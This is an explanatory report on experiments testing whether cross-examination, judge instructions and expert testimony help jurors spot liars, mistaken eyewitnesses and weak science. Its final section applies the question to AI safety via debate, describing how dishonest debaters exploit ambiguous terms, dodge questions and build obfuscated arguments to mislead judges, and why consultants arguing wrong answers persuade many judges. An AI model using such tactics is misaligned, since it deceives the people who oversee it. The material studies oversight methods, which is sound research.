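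Jurors did not rate truthful witnesses as significantly more honest than liars, and neither kind of cross-examination changed this. Greathouse does not report belief rates, so d′ cannot be calculated. As a rough guide to precision, if the jurors had given yes-or-no answers, the margin of error would have been about 9 percentage points for the difference in belief between truthful and lying witnesses, and about 20 for the gain from cross-examination. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that jurors were bad at telling liars from truthful witnesses, but it could have missed a moderate benefit from cross-examination.

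Late disclosure did make lying more unpleasant. On a nine-point scale of discomfort during cross-examination, liars averaged 5.65 when the footage came last and 3.92 when it came first. Truthful witnesses averaged 3.32 and 3.98 respectively. But witnesses reported this discomfort privately, and little of it showed. Observers counted seven behaviours, including smiles, pauses filled with "ah" and averted eyes, and only laughter differed between the two groups. Truthful witnesses laughed more under cross-examination, but averaged only 0.39 laughs each.

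Greathouse also concludes that truthful witnesses, unlike liars, could explain the footage when it came last. Her figures for how many witnesses offered an explanation do not really support this.

| When the lawyer revealed the footage | Truthful witnesses who explained it | Liars who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 36% |
| At the end | 20% | 15% |

Withholding the footage made liars less likely to offer an explanation, but most truthful witnesses did not offer one either. If half of all witnesses are lying, a missing explanation at the end raises the chance that a witness is lying only from 50% to about 52%. The difference between 20% and 15% is about one person if the groups were equal in size, with about 18 witnesses each.

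Late disclosure probably failed here because the footage did not contradict the lie. Every witness, truthful or lying, had stood next to the wallet. The liars lied about what their partner did with it, and they could still do that after admitting they had stood there. In the video shop, by contrast, the fingerprints contradicted something that thieves were tempted to say. Greathouse's lawyer also used the footage to imply that the witness was a thief or an accomplice, which might fluster an honest person too. Jurors rated witnesses as less consistent when the footage came last (6.19, against 8.18 when it came first), whether or not the witnesses were lying.

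The lies were also small. Witnesses could describe the scavenger hunt truthfully except for one detail, so they had little made-up material to keep consistent. A false alibi for an entire evening would give a cross-examiner more made-up details to question.

The research assistant who conducted the direct examinations in the experiment rated witnesses who falsely accused the partner as much more deceptive than those who accused him truthfully (5.98 against 3.02 on a nine-point scale). The cross-examiner's ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly. The first assistant had spent about ten minutes going over the questions with each witness beforehand, and may have heard their stories before the witnesses had refined them. But only one person filled each role, so the first assistant could simply have been better at detecting lies.

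Greathouse doubts that experienced lawyers would have done better than her assistants, who followed a script, partly because trial manuals tell lawyers to ask only questions they have prepared. But lawyers prepare questions for a particular witness, using what the investigation has found, whereas her assistants asked every witness the same questions. She also suggests that jurors might detect lies more easily in person than on video, but research on child witnesses gives little reason to expect this. According to the Scottish Government's *Pre-recorded evidence and juror decision-making*, jurors are not significantly better at recognising deception when a child testifies in open court than when they watch the child on a live link or a recording.

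### Children who lie

Cross-examination can get children to abandon a lie. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, coached some children to accuse a person of something they had not seen and others to deny something they had seen. A third group saw the event and was not coached. Most of the coached children lied as instructed in a first interview. Those who lied were more likely to tell the truth about the event under cross-examination than in a second round of direct questions, so the type of questioning mattered, not just being asked again.

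However, the experiment measured what children said, not whom jurors believed. Truthful children also often change their answers under cross-examination. In *Intermediaries and cross examination resilience in children*, barristers put seven false suggestions to children aged six to 11, and 94% of the children agreed with at least one. Children agreed significantly less often when they were helped by a registered intermediary, a specialist who helps vulnerable witnesses communicate. Jurors who see a child change an answer therefore need to know how hard the lawyer pushed and what answer the lawyer was pushing for.

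A questioner can instead make lying harder without suggesting any answers. Saykaly (2015), in *Assessing the Veracity of Children's Reports*, tried this with children aged nine to 12 who gave true or false accounts of a play session. The cross-examination included questions about events in reverse order, on the theory that this would overload liars already working hard to keep up a story. Truthful children found it easier to stick to their accounts. But children in general had trouble recalling events in order, forwards or backwards, so a muddled answer was not a clear sign of lying.

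Adults who watched were right 49.4% of the time after the direct examination and 52.3% after the cross-examination, both close to chance. Saykaly also found that they became more accurate about the false reports. That finding alone could mean that they had become more doubtful of all the reports, true or false. If half of the reports were false and accuracy on those rose by more than about six points, accuracy on the true ones must have fallen.

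### Experts who rely on weak research

American courts rely on cross-examination to deal with weak science too. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit over birth defects blamed on a morning-sickness drug, the U.S. Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. For weak evidence that judges still admit, the Court named cross-examination, opposing evidence, and jury instructions on the burden of proof as safeguards.

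In experiments on these safeguards, researchers vary the quality of the study that an expert describes and test whether jurors give the better study more weight. This is slightly different from what the eyewitness experiments measure, because an expert with a poor study may still be right. Jurors who do well on this test can recognise when a conclusion is poorly supported, but not necessarily when it is false.

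A lawyer can damage an expert's credibility without identifying a real flaw. In a 1990 experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders, which Greathouse describes, a lawyer asked an expert witness whether colleagues thought poorly of the expert's work. Jurors found the expert less credible whether the expert agreed, denied it, or never answered because the other lawyer objected. An honest expert with a sound study would be just as vulnerable to that question, and cross-examination helps only if jurors respond differently when the criticism is true.

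The clearest evidence that cross-examination can help jurors recognize weak science comes from an experiment that Jacqueline Austin and Margaret Kovera published in 2015. Austin describes it in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (2013). Students watched an expert testify about eyewitness identification, based on a study with or without a control group. The opposing lawyer then either questioned the expert at length about the research methods or only attacked the expert's credentials. After the questions about methods, students rated the study as more valid if it had a control group. After the attack on credentials, they rated it highly either way.

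Austin adds that participants noticed the missing control group even without the scientific questions, and that the questions only strengthened the effect. That is hard to reconcile with those uniformly high ratings. On either account, the questions about methods helped jurors discriminate better than the attack on credentials did. As Austin describes the design, though, every juror heard some cross-examination, so part of the advantage could have come from the attack on credentials distracting jurors from a flaw they would otherwise have noticed.

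The same approach failed with other flaws. In a 1999 experiment by Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, students heard an expert on sexual harassment whose study either measured what it was supposed to measure (good construct validity) or did not. Questions about the research methods did not help the students tell the difference.

In her dissertation, Austin then tested two more flaws, both in an expert's measurement of a child's intelligence. In one version, the expert already expected a particular result, which can bias a tester. In another, the test had low reliability, meaning it gave less consistent scores. The 192 mock jurors rated the flawed testing no lower than the sound testing, even after a lawyer or judge had exposed the problem. Chorn and Kovera published the research in 2019 (Chorn is Austin's later surname), and Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate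 jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarizes it.

Cross-examination had a fairly good chance of exposing the problem with the tester's expectations, since the expert openly admitted that these could have made her results invalid. It had less chance of exposing the weaker test's poor reliability, because the expert described that reliability as average, which may not have sounded like much of a flaw.

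Judges and lawyers were not much better. In the same research, the quality of the testing did not affect whether 111 judges would admit the evidence or whether 95 lawyers would try to exclude it. The lawyers rated the unreliable test lower but did not write cross-examination questions that would expose its unreliability. They did not rate the biased testing lower, but some wrote questions about the bias. Many jurors would therefore not hear a good scientific cross-examination, even if they could learn from one.

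### Opposing experts

A party can also call its own expert to explain what is wrong with the other side's science. Lora Levett and Kovera tested this in 2008 with a written transcript of a child sexual abuse case. The defence expert's research was either sound or flawed, and the prosecution either called no expert, called one who ignored the flaws, or called one who explained them. Jurors were more likely to convict when a prosecution expert testified, whether or not that expert discussed the defence expert's research. The effect was as large when the research was sound as when it was flawed, so the testimony created general doubt about the research.

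In a second experiment, published in 2009, Levett and Kovera found that jurors were a little better at telling weak studies from stronger ones. When the opposing expert explained the methodological problem, jurors rated a study without a control group as less valid than one with a control group, and rated the expert who relied on it as less competent. But their verdicts did not reflect this. Jurors can learn that a study is weak and still not know how much less likely its conclusion is to be true, or how much that should matter to the case.

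### Why did jurors notice a missing control group?

| Experiment | Flaw | How jurors heard about it | Did it help them tell good research from bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovera and colleagues, 1999 | Poor construct validity | Cross-examination | No |
| Levett and Kovera, 2008 | Missing control group or another design flaw | Opposing expert | No |
| Levett and Kovera, 2009 | Missing control group | Opposing expert | Yes, in ratings but not verdicts |
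| Austin and Kovera, 2015 | Missing control group | Long cross-examination | Yes, in ratings |
| Chorn and Kovera, 2019 | Biased testing or low reliability | Cross-examination | No |

The simplest explanation is that a missing control group is easy to understand. Suppose an expert reports that 60% of witnesses to a violent crime picked the wrong person. That figure isn't evidence that violence harms memory unless we know how often witnesses to a calmer event made the same mistake. A lawyer can explain this in a sentence or two, and the expert either had a comparison group or didn't. To assess reliability, jurors have to judge how much inconsistency is too much, which a lawyer can't easily teach them in a few minutes.

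Some jurors also notice a missing control group without help. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, found that jurors rated an expert's evidence lower when the study had no control group, but not when it had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or when the researcher's expectations could have influenced it. Cross-examination may therefore work best when it draws attention to a problem that jurors can already understand. However, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognise in several studies. In Levett and Kovera (2008), jurors missed one even after an expert had explained it.

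The jurors in the successful experiment may also have been unusual. Austin points out that they were students, some of whom may have learned about control groups in psychology classes, and that other jurors might do worse. This can't be the only reason for the success, because students also took part in the 1999 experiment, where cross-examination failed. The 2015 experiment used a different flaw and a more extensive cross-examination than the 1999 one, so it is impossible to tell which change made the difference. An experiment that used the same long cross-examination for several flaws, with jurors from the general public, would be more informative than another experiment about control groups.

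Chorn and Kovera count two studies in which cross-examination taught jurors about missing control groups. The other is probably a 2009 experiment by Salerno and McCauley, in which one expert had strong research and the opposing expert had weak research with no proper control group. Jurors who heard both experts cross-examined found the expert with weak research less credible than jurors who heard no cross-examination did. But, as Austin notes, only that expert faced questions about research methods. The same questions might have hurt the expert with strong research just as much.

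Jurors' response to badly run lineups also suggests that they do better with flaws they can see for themselves. In *How effective are the cross-examination and expert testimony safeguards?*, Devenport, Stinson and colleagues (2002) showed 800 mock jurors a videotaped trial, varying the evidence about how the police had chosen the fillers, instructed the witness and presented the lineup. Jurors were sensitive to poorly chosen fillers but only minimally sensitive to the other two problems. Anyone can see that a lineup is unfair if the suspect stands out, whereas the students who tried to predict Malpass and Devine's results saw no danger in biased instructions. Expert testimony about the research made jurors more sensitive to biased instructions, but not to problems with the fillers or the presentation.

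Despite its title, the experiment varied the lineup and whether there was an expert, but not whether there was cross-examination, so it can't show how much cross-examination added.

Jurors sometimes respond to evidence of an expert's bias. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, gave people at a county courthouse a hypothetical case that depended on a forensic dentist's testimony. Jurors found him less credible when cross-examination showed that his conclusions were subjective and that he had seen irrelevant information that might have biased him. This looks more promising than Chorn and Kovera's result with the intelligence test, but jurors may have doubted the dentist simply because a lawyer challenged him. If cross-examination helped them tell stronger evidence from weaker, the same challenge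 should do less damage to the credibility of a dentist who had not seen the biasing information.

Better explanations may help jurors with harder flaws. Kovera describes a 2015 experiment she conducted with Jones, in which an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and how they undermined its conclusions. Those jurors made better use of the criticism, unlike jurors in earlier experiments who had only heard or read it. A cross-examiner would find this harder because he has to make his points by questioning an expert who has little reason to help him.

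## If cross-examination only makes jurors more doubtful, is that still worth having?

Even if cross-examination rarely helps jurors tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, a lawyer might still defend it because it makes jurors more doubtful in general. If jurors trust eyewitnesses too much, and a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal, then making jurors harder to convince protects innocent people. However, cross-examination does not always make jurors more doubtful. It did when Wells and Leippe's questioner exposed witnesses' errors about their surroundings, but not when Lebensfeld and Smalarz's questioner asked about feedback.

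### Do jurors believe too many witnesses?

The 1981 jurors believed witnesses who had a poor view of the thief nearly twice as often as those witnesses were right. More recent evidence suggests a milder bias toward belief. In *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, Helm and Chen (2025) showed 487 American adults recordings of witnesses to a videotaped laptop theft. The witnesses had picked someone from a lineup and answered neutral questions about their choice. Each viewer judged two correct identifications and two mistaken ones. Viewers believed 78% of the correct identifications and 37% of the mistaken ones (a d′ of about 1.1). Overall, they believed about 58% of the identifications, although only 50% were correct.

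Whether this is too trusting depends on how many witnesses are accurate. If 90% of the identifications had been correct, the same viewers would have believed only 74% of them, which is too few. Nobody knows what share of witnesses in real trials are accurate. Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, cite field experiments in which witnesses were right about half the time, but the share is probably higher in court because cases are screened before trial.

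The claim that wrongful convictions are worse than wrongful acquittals usually comes from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The U.S. Supreme Court has often quoted him, but most Americans disagree. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, 63% of respondents in surveys of more than 12,000 people rated the two errors as equally harmful. Mock jurors who agreed, or who thought wrongful acquittals were worse, were more likely to convict. In a newer study, reminding mock jurors of Blackstone's ratio did not change that.

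The survey researchers point out that when a crime really happened, convicting an innocent person also lets the guilty one go free. This is a reason to treat wrongful convictions as worse than wrongful acquittals, but a weaker one than it may seem, because acquitting the innocent person only gives the police a reason to keep looking for the culprit.

### Counting the errors

At the belief rates in Wells and Leippe's experiment, exposing witnesses' errors would lead jurors to believe 13 fewer of every 100 mistaken witnesses and 37 fewer of every 100 accurate ones. That would be worthwhile only if believing a mistaken witness is at least 37 ÷ 13, or about 2.8, times as bad as disbelieving an accurate one.

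If the mix is uneven, the break-even ratio becomes:

(share of witnesses who are accurate × fall in belief in accurate witnesses) ÷ (share who are mistaken × fall in belief in mistaken witnesses)

If 90% of witnesses are accurate, this is (0.9 × 37) ÷ (0.1 × 13), or about 26. The table gives the total harm from jurors' errors in judging 200 witnesses, counting the harm of disbelieving one accurate witness as 1.

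| Share accurate | Cost of believing a mistaken witness | Errors left alone | Errors exposed | Every witness disbelieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 96 | 120 | 100 |
| 50% | 10 | 735 | 642 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 | 187 | 228 | 180 |

If accurate and mistaken witnesses are equally common, and believing a mistaken witness counts ten times as much as disbelieving an accurate one (Blackstone's ratio), exposing errors lowers the weighted error total from 735 to 642. Disbelieving every witness would lower it to 100 without any cross-examination. Under these assumptions, almost anything that makes jurors believe fewer people will lower the total, so the drop does not show that cross-examination helped jurors tell who was right.

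A fairer test is to compare exposing errors with rejecting witnesses at random. Suppose jurors watched the milder questioning and then randomly rejected 18% of the witnesses they believed. They would believe 58 of the mistaken witnesses, the same number as after the errors were exposed, but 61 of the accurate ones instead of 38. Either method would prevent 13 false beliefs, but exposing errors led jurors to reject 37 more accurate witnesses, whereas random rejection would add only 14.

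Those figures come from a small experiment in which cross-examination mostly made jurors doubt the accurate witnesses. General doubt, which leaves d′ unchanged, is easier to justify. In the invented example, belief fell from 80% to 60% for accurate witnesses and from 60% to 36% for mistaken ones. The break-even ratio there is about 0.8 with equal numbers of each and 7.5 if 90% of witnesses are accurate, so someone who accepts Blackstone's ratio should prefer the added doubt in both cases. But jurors could get the same result without cross-examination, by demanding more before they believed any witness.

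Disbelieving every witness would be unworkable, because many crimes would become impossible to prosecute and criminals would soon learn this. The calculation also treats believing a witness as the same as convicting the defendant, but real juries usually have other evidence. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning against judging a safeguard by how many mistaken witnesses it leads jurors to reject.

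### Doubt from judges and experts

Courts that want more doubtful jurors can have the judge warn them or let a psychologist testify about memory. Researchers who have studied both methods distinguish sensitivity, in which jurors give more weight to strong identifications than to weak ones, from scepticism, in which they discount strong and weak alike. Sensitivity corresponds roughly to telling accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones, and scepticism to general doubt. The match is only rough because most of the experiments use a scripted witness and vary the circumstances of the identification, so they can't measure whether jurors believe the witnesses who are right.

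Papailiou and colleagues tested New Jersey's instruction with 335 online participants, who watched a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the strong version, the officer running the lineup did not know who the suspect was, used eight photographs and warned the witness that the culprit might be absent. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, used five photographs, gave no warning and told the witness afterwards that the choice was right. Every version of the trial included cross-examination. The table compares the results with two other experiments that Papailiou and colleagues describe. Greene tested the older *Telfaire* instruction, a general caution about eyewitnesses. Pawlenko and colleagues had 293 students read about a murder trial after showing some of them 24 slides on how to assess an identification.

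| Experiment | Weak identification, usual procedure | Strong identification, usual procedure | Weak, with new guidance | Strong, with new guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | 3% convicted | 41% | 3% | 7% |
| Papailiou and colleagues | 23% | 26% | 9% | 12% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | about 30% | about 30% | 16% | 55% |

New Jersey's instruction made jurors more sceptical but hardly better at telling strong identifications from weak ones. If we treat strong identifications as accurate witnesses and weak ones as mistaken witnesses, c (reluctance to convict) rose from 0.69 to 1.26, while d′ (ability to tell the two apart) rose only from 0.10 to 0.17. Greene's instruction reduced convictions only in the strong case, partly because there were already very few in the weak case. The slides made jurors more willing to convict on a strong identification and less willing on a weak one, which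 is what a court would want.

It is unclear why New Jersey's instruction had the effect it did. The instruction, which lawyers call the *Henderson* instruction after the case that led to it, took about 15 minutes to read, compared with five for the standard one, in a trial that lasted little more than half an hour. Jurors may have reacted to its length, or inferred that the judge distrusted this particular witness. The effect is also not very consistent. Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, randomly assigned 452 participants to 20 versions of a videotaped trial and found that no version of the instruction changed verdicts. Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Henderson Instructions*, found that it made jurors more sceptical of the identification but did not change their verdicts.

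Instructions may work better when they help jurors apply the advice. Jones (2015), in *Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy*, shortened New Jersey's instruction and added prompts about how each circumstance affects accuracy. Jurors who heard this version were more sensitive than those who heard the original to how well the witness had been able to see the culprit.

In some experiments, expert testimony has made jurors more sensitive to the quality of eyewitness evidence. Penrod and Cutler describe one in which Cutler, Penrod and Dexter showed 538 students a robbery trial. In the version with poor witnessing conditions, the robber wore a disguise and showed his gun, the lineup took place two weeks later, and the police gave biased instructions. In the version with good conditions, the robber wore no disguise and hid his gun, the lineup took place two days later, and the instructions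 were neutral. Some students also heard a psychologist, called by the defence and cross-examined by the prosecution, explain how such conditions affect memory.

Without the psychologist, better circumstances barely raised students' estimates that the identification was correct (d = 0.12, or about an eighth of a standard deviation between the averages). With the psychologist, the difference was 0.53, and students did not become more sceptical overall. They already knew some of what he told them. When asked directly, students who had heard about the disguise rated it as much more harmful to accuracy (d = 2.30), but without his help they made little use of that knowledge in judging the witness. Jurors may likewise agree that a fact established in cross-examination is important, yet not change their conclusion.

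Circumstances had a large effect on verdicts when the psychologist described the research only in words (d = 0.94) but almost none when he added percentages from experiments (d = 0.08). This difference is hard to explain, because accurate numbers should not make people less discerning, and chance may have exaggerated it.

In a second experiment, with 290 students, 57% convicted when no expert testified. When a court-appointed expert gave the defence expert's testimony in answer to the judge's questions, only 30% convicted, and students became more sceptical without becoming more sensitive. When each side called an expert, 42% convicted, and students became both more sceptical and more sensitive. Penrod and Cutler suggest that students weighed a partisan expert's testimony together with the eyewitness's but treated the court-appointed expert's testimony separately. If so, opposing experts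 can make jurors think harder about how expert testimony applies to the case. But only about 48 students heard each form of expert testimony, and in Levett and Kovera's 2008 experiment an opposing expert produced only general doubt.

Studies of expert testimony have more often found increased scepticism than increased sensitivity. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a summary of studies before 1995, in which expert testimony increased scepticism in 10 of 12 studies and sensitivity in only two of the eight that could measure it. Jones and colleagues also found an increase only in scepticism. But *The Timing of Expert Testimony on Juror Assessments of Eyewitness Reliability* (2026) reports that expert testimony made 431 participants more sensitive to whether a lineup was fair. The researchers had expected that hearing the expert before the eyewitness would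 help, but it only made participants more sceptical.

Experiments with real witnesses are less encouraging. Expert testimony made jurors less likely to believe the witnesses on the 1981 recordings, but jurors were still right only about half the time. Helm and Chen gave some viewers a traditional warning that convincing witnesses can be wrong, and told others how often witnesses are right, on average, at low, moderate and high confidence. Neither instruction significantly changed how often viewers judged correct or mistaken identifications accurately, though there were slight signs that the traditional warning made viewers more doubtful in general.

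Doubt is most useful when someone directs it at unreliable testimony. In *Keep it simple*, an expert's plain advice helped potential jurors discount the confidence a witness expressed in court without discounting confidence expressed at the lineup. Papailiou and colleagues suggest letting judges omit warnings about lineups that the police ran well. If a judge read New Jersey's instruction only for weak identifications, jurors would convict in 9% of weak cases and 26% of strong ones, based on the rates in their experiment. The improvement would come from the judge's ability to recognise a good lineup, because the jurors would be no more discerning.

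Defence lawyers can't be expected to be so selective. As Cutler and Penrod observe, they make every attempt to discredit an eyewitness, and that is their job whether or not the witness is right. An accurate witness's main protection is that the lawyer may find less to attack, but the experiments on errors and contradictions suggest that this protection is weak.

### Benefits that verdicts do not measure

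Cross-examination can also bring out facts that someone else can check. All 64 witnesses in Lebensfeld and Smalarz's study who had received feedback said so when asked. In a real case, such an answer could lead a lawyer to question the officer who ran the lineup or to request a recording. Even an accurate detail can point to the wrong person until someone learns what explains it. One teller in the Deckinga case remembered that the robber had a noticeable front tooth, and Deckinga had a discoloured one. Jerome Clepper later revealed that he had put aluminium foil over a front tooth for one of the robberies.

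The experiments give fairly good evidence that questioning can elicit useful facts, at least soon after the event. But both adults and children can become less accurate under cross-examination, so new facts are most valuable when other evidence can confirm them. None of these experiments tracked what happened when a fact from testimony was investigated, so they cannot show how often such facts change the outcome of a case.

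The prospect of cross-examination might also deter people from giving false testimony. Mock-trial experiments would miss this benefit because a liar who is deterred never testifies, and there seems to be no direct evidence of it from other experiments either. Greathouse's liars found it more unpleasant when the lawyer saved the security footage for the end, and that might deter some people. But she had instructed them to lie, so the experiment could not measure deterrence. A better test would give people a reason to lie, tell only some of them to expect cross-examination, and compare how often the two groups lie.

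The threat of cross-examination can't deter sincerely mistaken witnesses, because they aren't lying. The 1981 experiment on preparation found that expecting a hostile cross-examination can make these witnesses more confident. That harm has to be weighed against any deterrent effect on liars.

Defendants also have a right to challenge their accusers, which the Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects. The support for this benefit is legal and moral rather than experimental. American courts often defend the right as a way of finding the truth, but that is not its only justification. Epstein cites *United States v. Owens* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that cross-examination satisfied the right even though the witness no longer remembered the event and could only answer questions about his earlier statements. Questioning such a witness may do little to establish what happened,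 but it gives the defendant a chance to answer the accusation before the state punishes him.

Fairness of this kind is a good reason to allow cross-examination even if it never improves a verdict, but it doesn't justify leaving out other safeguards. When the Court in *Watkins* relied on cross-examination instead of requiring a separate hearing on the identifications, it made a claim about how well cross-examination works that needs evidence.

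## Do adversarial exchanges between AI systems help judges find the right answer?

AI safety researchers have proposed a method similar to an adversarial trial for supervising AI systems that know more than whoever checks their work. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who could not have settled the question alone chooses between them. In most experiments with human judges, people who read such debates have been right about ten percentage points more often than people given one AI system's argument for an assigned answer. Results are much less consistent when AI models are the judges.

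### How debate and consultancy work

Developers train AI models partly on ratings that people or other models give their answers. If the raters can't tell a right answer from one that only sounds right, training rewards whatever sounds right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

1. Researchers take a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and assign one answer to each of two copies of the same AI model.
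2. Both copies write an opening argument and then reply to each other for a few rounds, each trying to get the judge to choose its answer.
3. The judge, who is a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and chooses. In some versions the judge can also put questions to the debaters.

The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. When a debater makes a false claim, its opponent can show why the claim is false, and the judge only has to follow that argument. If that is right, training models to win debates would also train them to make claims that their opponents can't refute.

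In consultancy, one AI system, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is right in half of the sessions, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time, the same as by guessing. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

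### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people playing the AI systems. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe how one debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other defended a worse answer by any means available. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points.

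The team then made the debaters focus on one claim at a time, and the dishonest ones exploited ambiguous words. Suppose a debater says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He argues that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If his opponent challenges the second claim, he says that "between" includes both ends, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If his opponent objects that he has counted 5 twice, he says that the second range starts just after 5. Each reply seems reasonable by itself, and a judge with little time may not notice that they contradict each other.

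Barnes and colleagues responded with a rule they call cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument will be attacked later, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it says that the second range excludes 5, the second claim is false, because 7 is the only prime left. If it says that the range includes 5, the total is wrong. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

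Besides the copying, this differs from courtroom cross-examination because the judge does not watch the questioning and sees only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote. The questioner may also ask the same thing about ten times and pick the most useful reply. Copying is easy with an AI model. For people, the team suggested going back to the earlier point, fixing the answer and replaying the debate from there.

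In theory, cross-examination greatly widens the range of problems that a judge with limited time can settle correctly, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples, but they had given up statistical comparisons for quick trials, so they do not say how much it improved judges' accuracy.

### Arguments too long for either side to check

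Cross-examination did not solve another problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the error either.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number has smaller factors without finding them. Suppose the dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors, which is far too hard in practice. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say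 the same about the honest debater's proof.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would work, because the judge could learn that proving a number has factors is much easier than finding them. They were more worried about physics, where they could build such arguments for every question they had been studying. To build one, the debater picks a related claim that would be true if the dishonest answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

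Spot checks hardly help a judge tell whether a long argument is sound. Suppose half of all long arguments are sound and the other half each contain one bad step among 200. A judge who checks ten random steps of a flawed argument will find the bad one 5% of the time. If all ten steps are fine, the chance that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to about 49%. Cross-examination doesn't help much either. It catches debaters who change their meaning, but a debater who doesn't know where the error is can answer every question consistently, much as a sincerely mistaken eyewitness can.

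*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a way round this. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. In the RSA example, an estimator could give each of the two claims an even chance of being true. A prover who doesn't know the factors either would struggle to show that these probabilities are wrong, and so would struggle to establish the conclusion, which needs both claims.

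The method favours correct arguments only if small changes in the probabilities do not change the answer. Without that condition, an honest estimator can still defeat any incorrect argument, but a correct argument may not win. The guarantee is mathematical, and results in practice have been less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the two roles on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives despite rewards designed to match the theory.

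### First experiments, 2022 to 2024

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the mixed results of early studies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues got a better result by letting the debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In both experiments, judges knew which quotations from the story were genuine. The table gives the share of right answers.

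| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues worked harder to make their models persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates, where it helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate in consultancy, where it helped consultants with the wrong answer more.

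In these experiments, a debater defending the wrong answer faced an opponent who could quote the sentence that refuted it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and his co-workers tested model judges on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks, and in many of them the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

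### People who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people recruited online to judge claims about COVID-19. They chose a subject on which people already have opinions, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story.

Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The AI systems were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them in both debate and consultancy. Each judge answered before and after the exchange.

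| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The two consultancy rows combine the published figures for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer. Across both rows, judges were right 60% of the time, ten percentage points below debate. Right consultants helped about as much as wrong ones hurt, so consultancy seems to do nothing on average. Judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent (d′ of about 0.67), but were far too ready to believe it (c of about −0.66).

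Judges who disagreed with a consultant seem to have given in more often than they resisted, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist. In their data, consultants with the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, and consultants with the wrong answer persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. Debate's advantage was 15 points among judges with mainstream views but about five among sceptics, and the five-point advantage could be chance.

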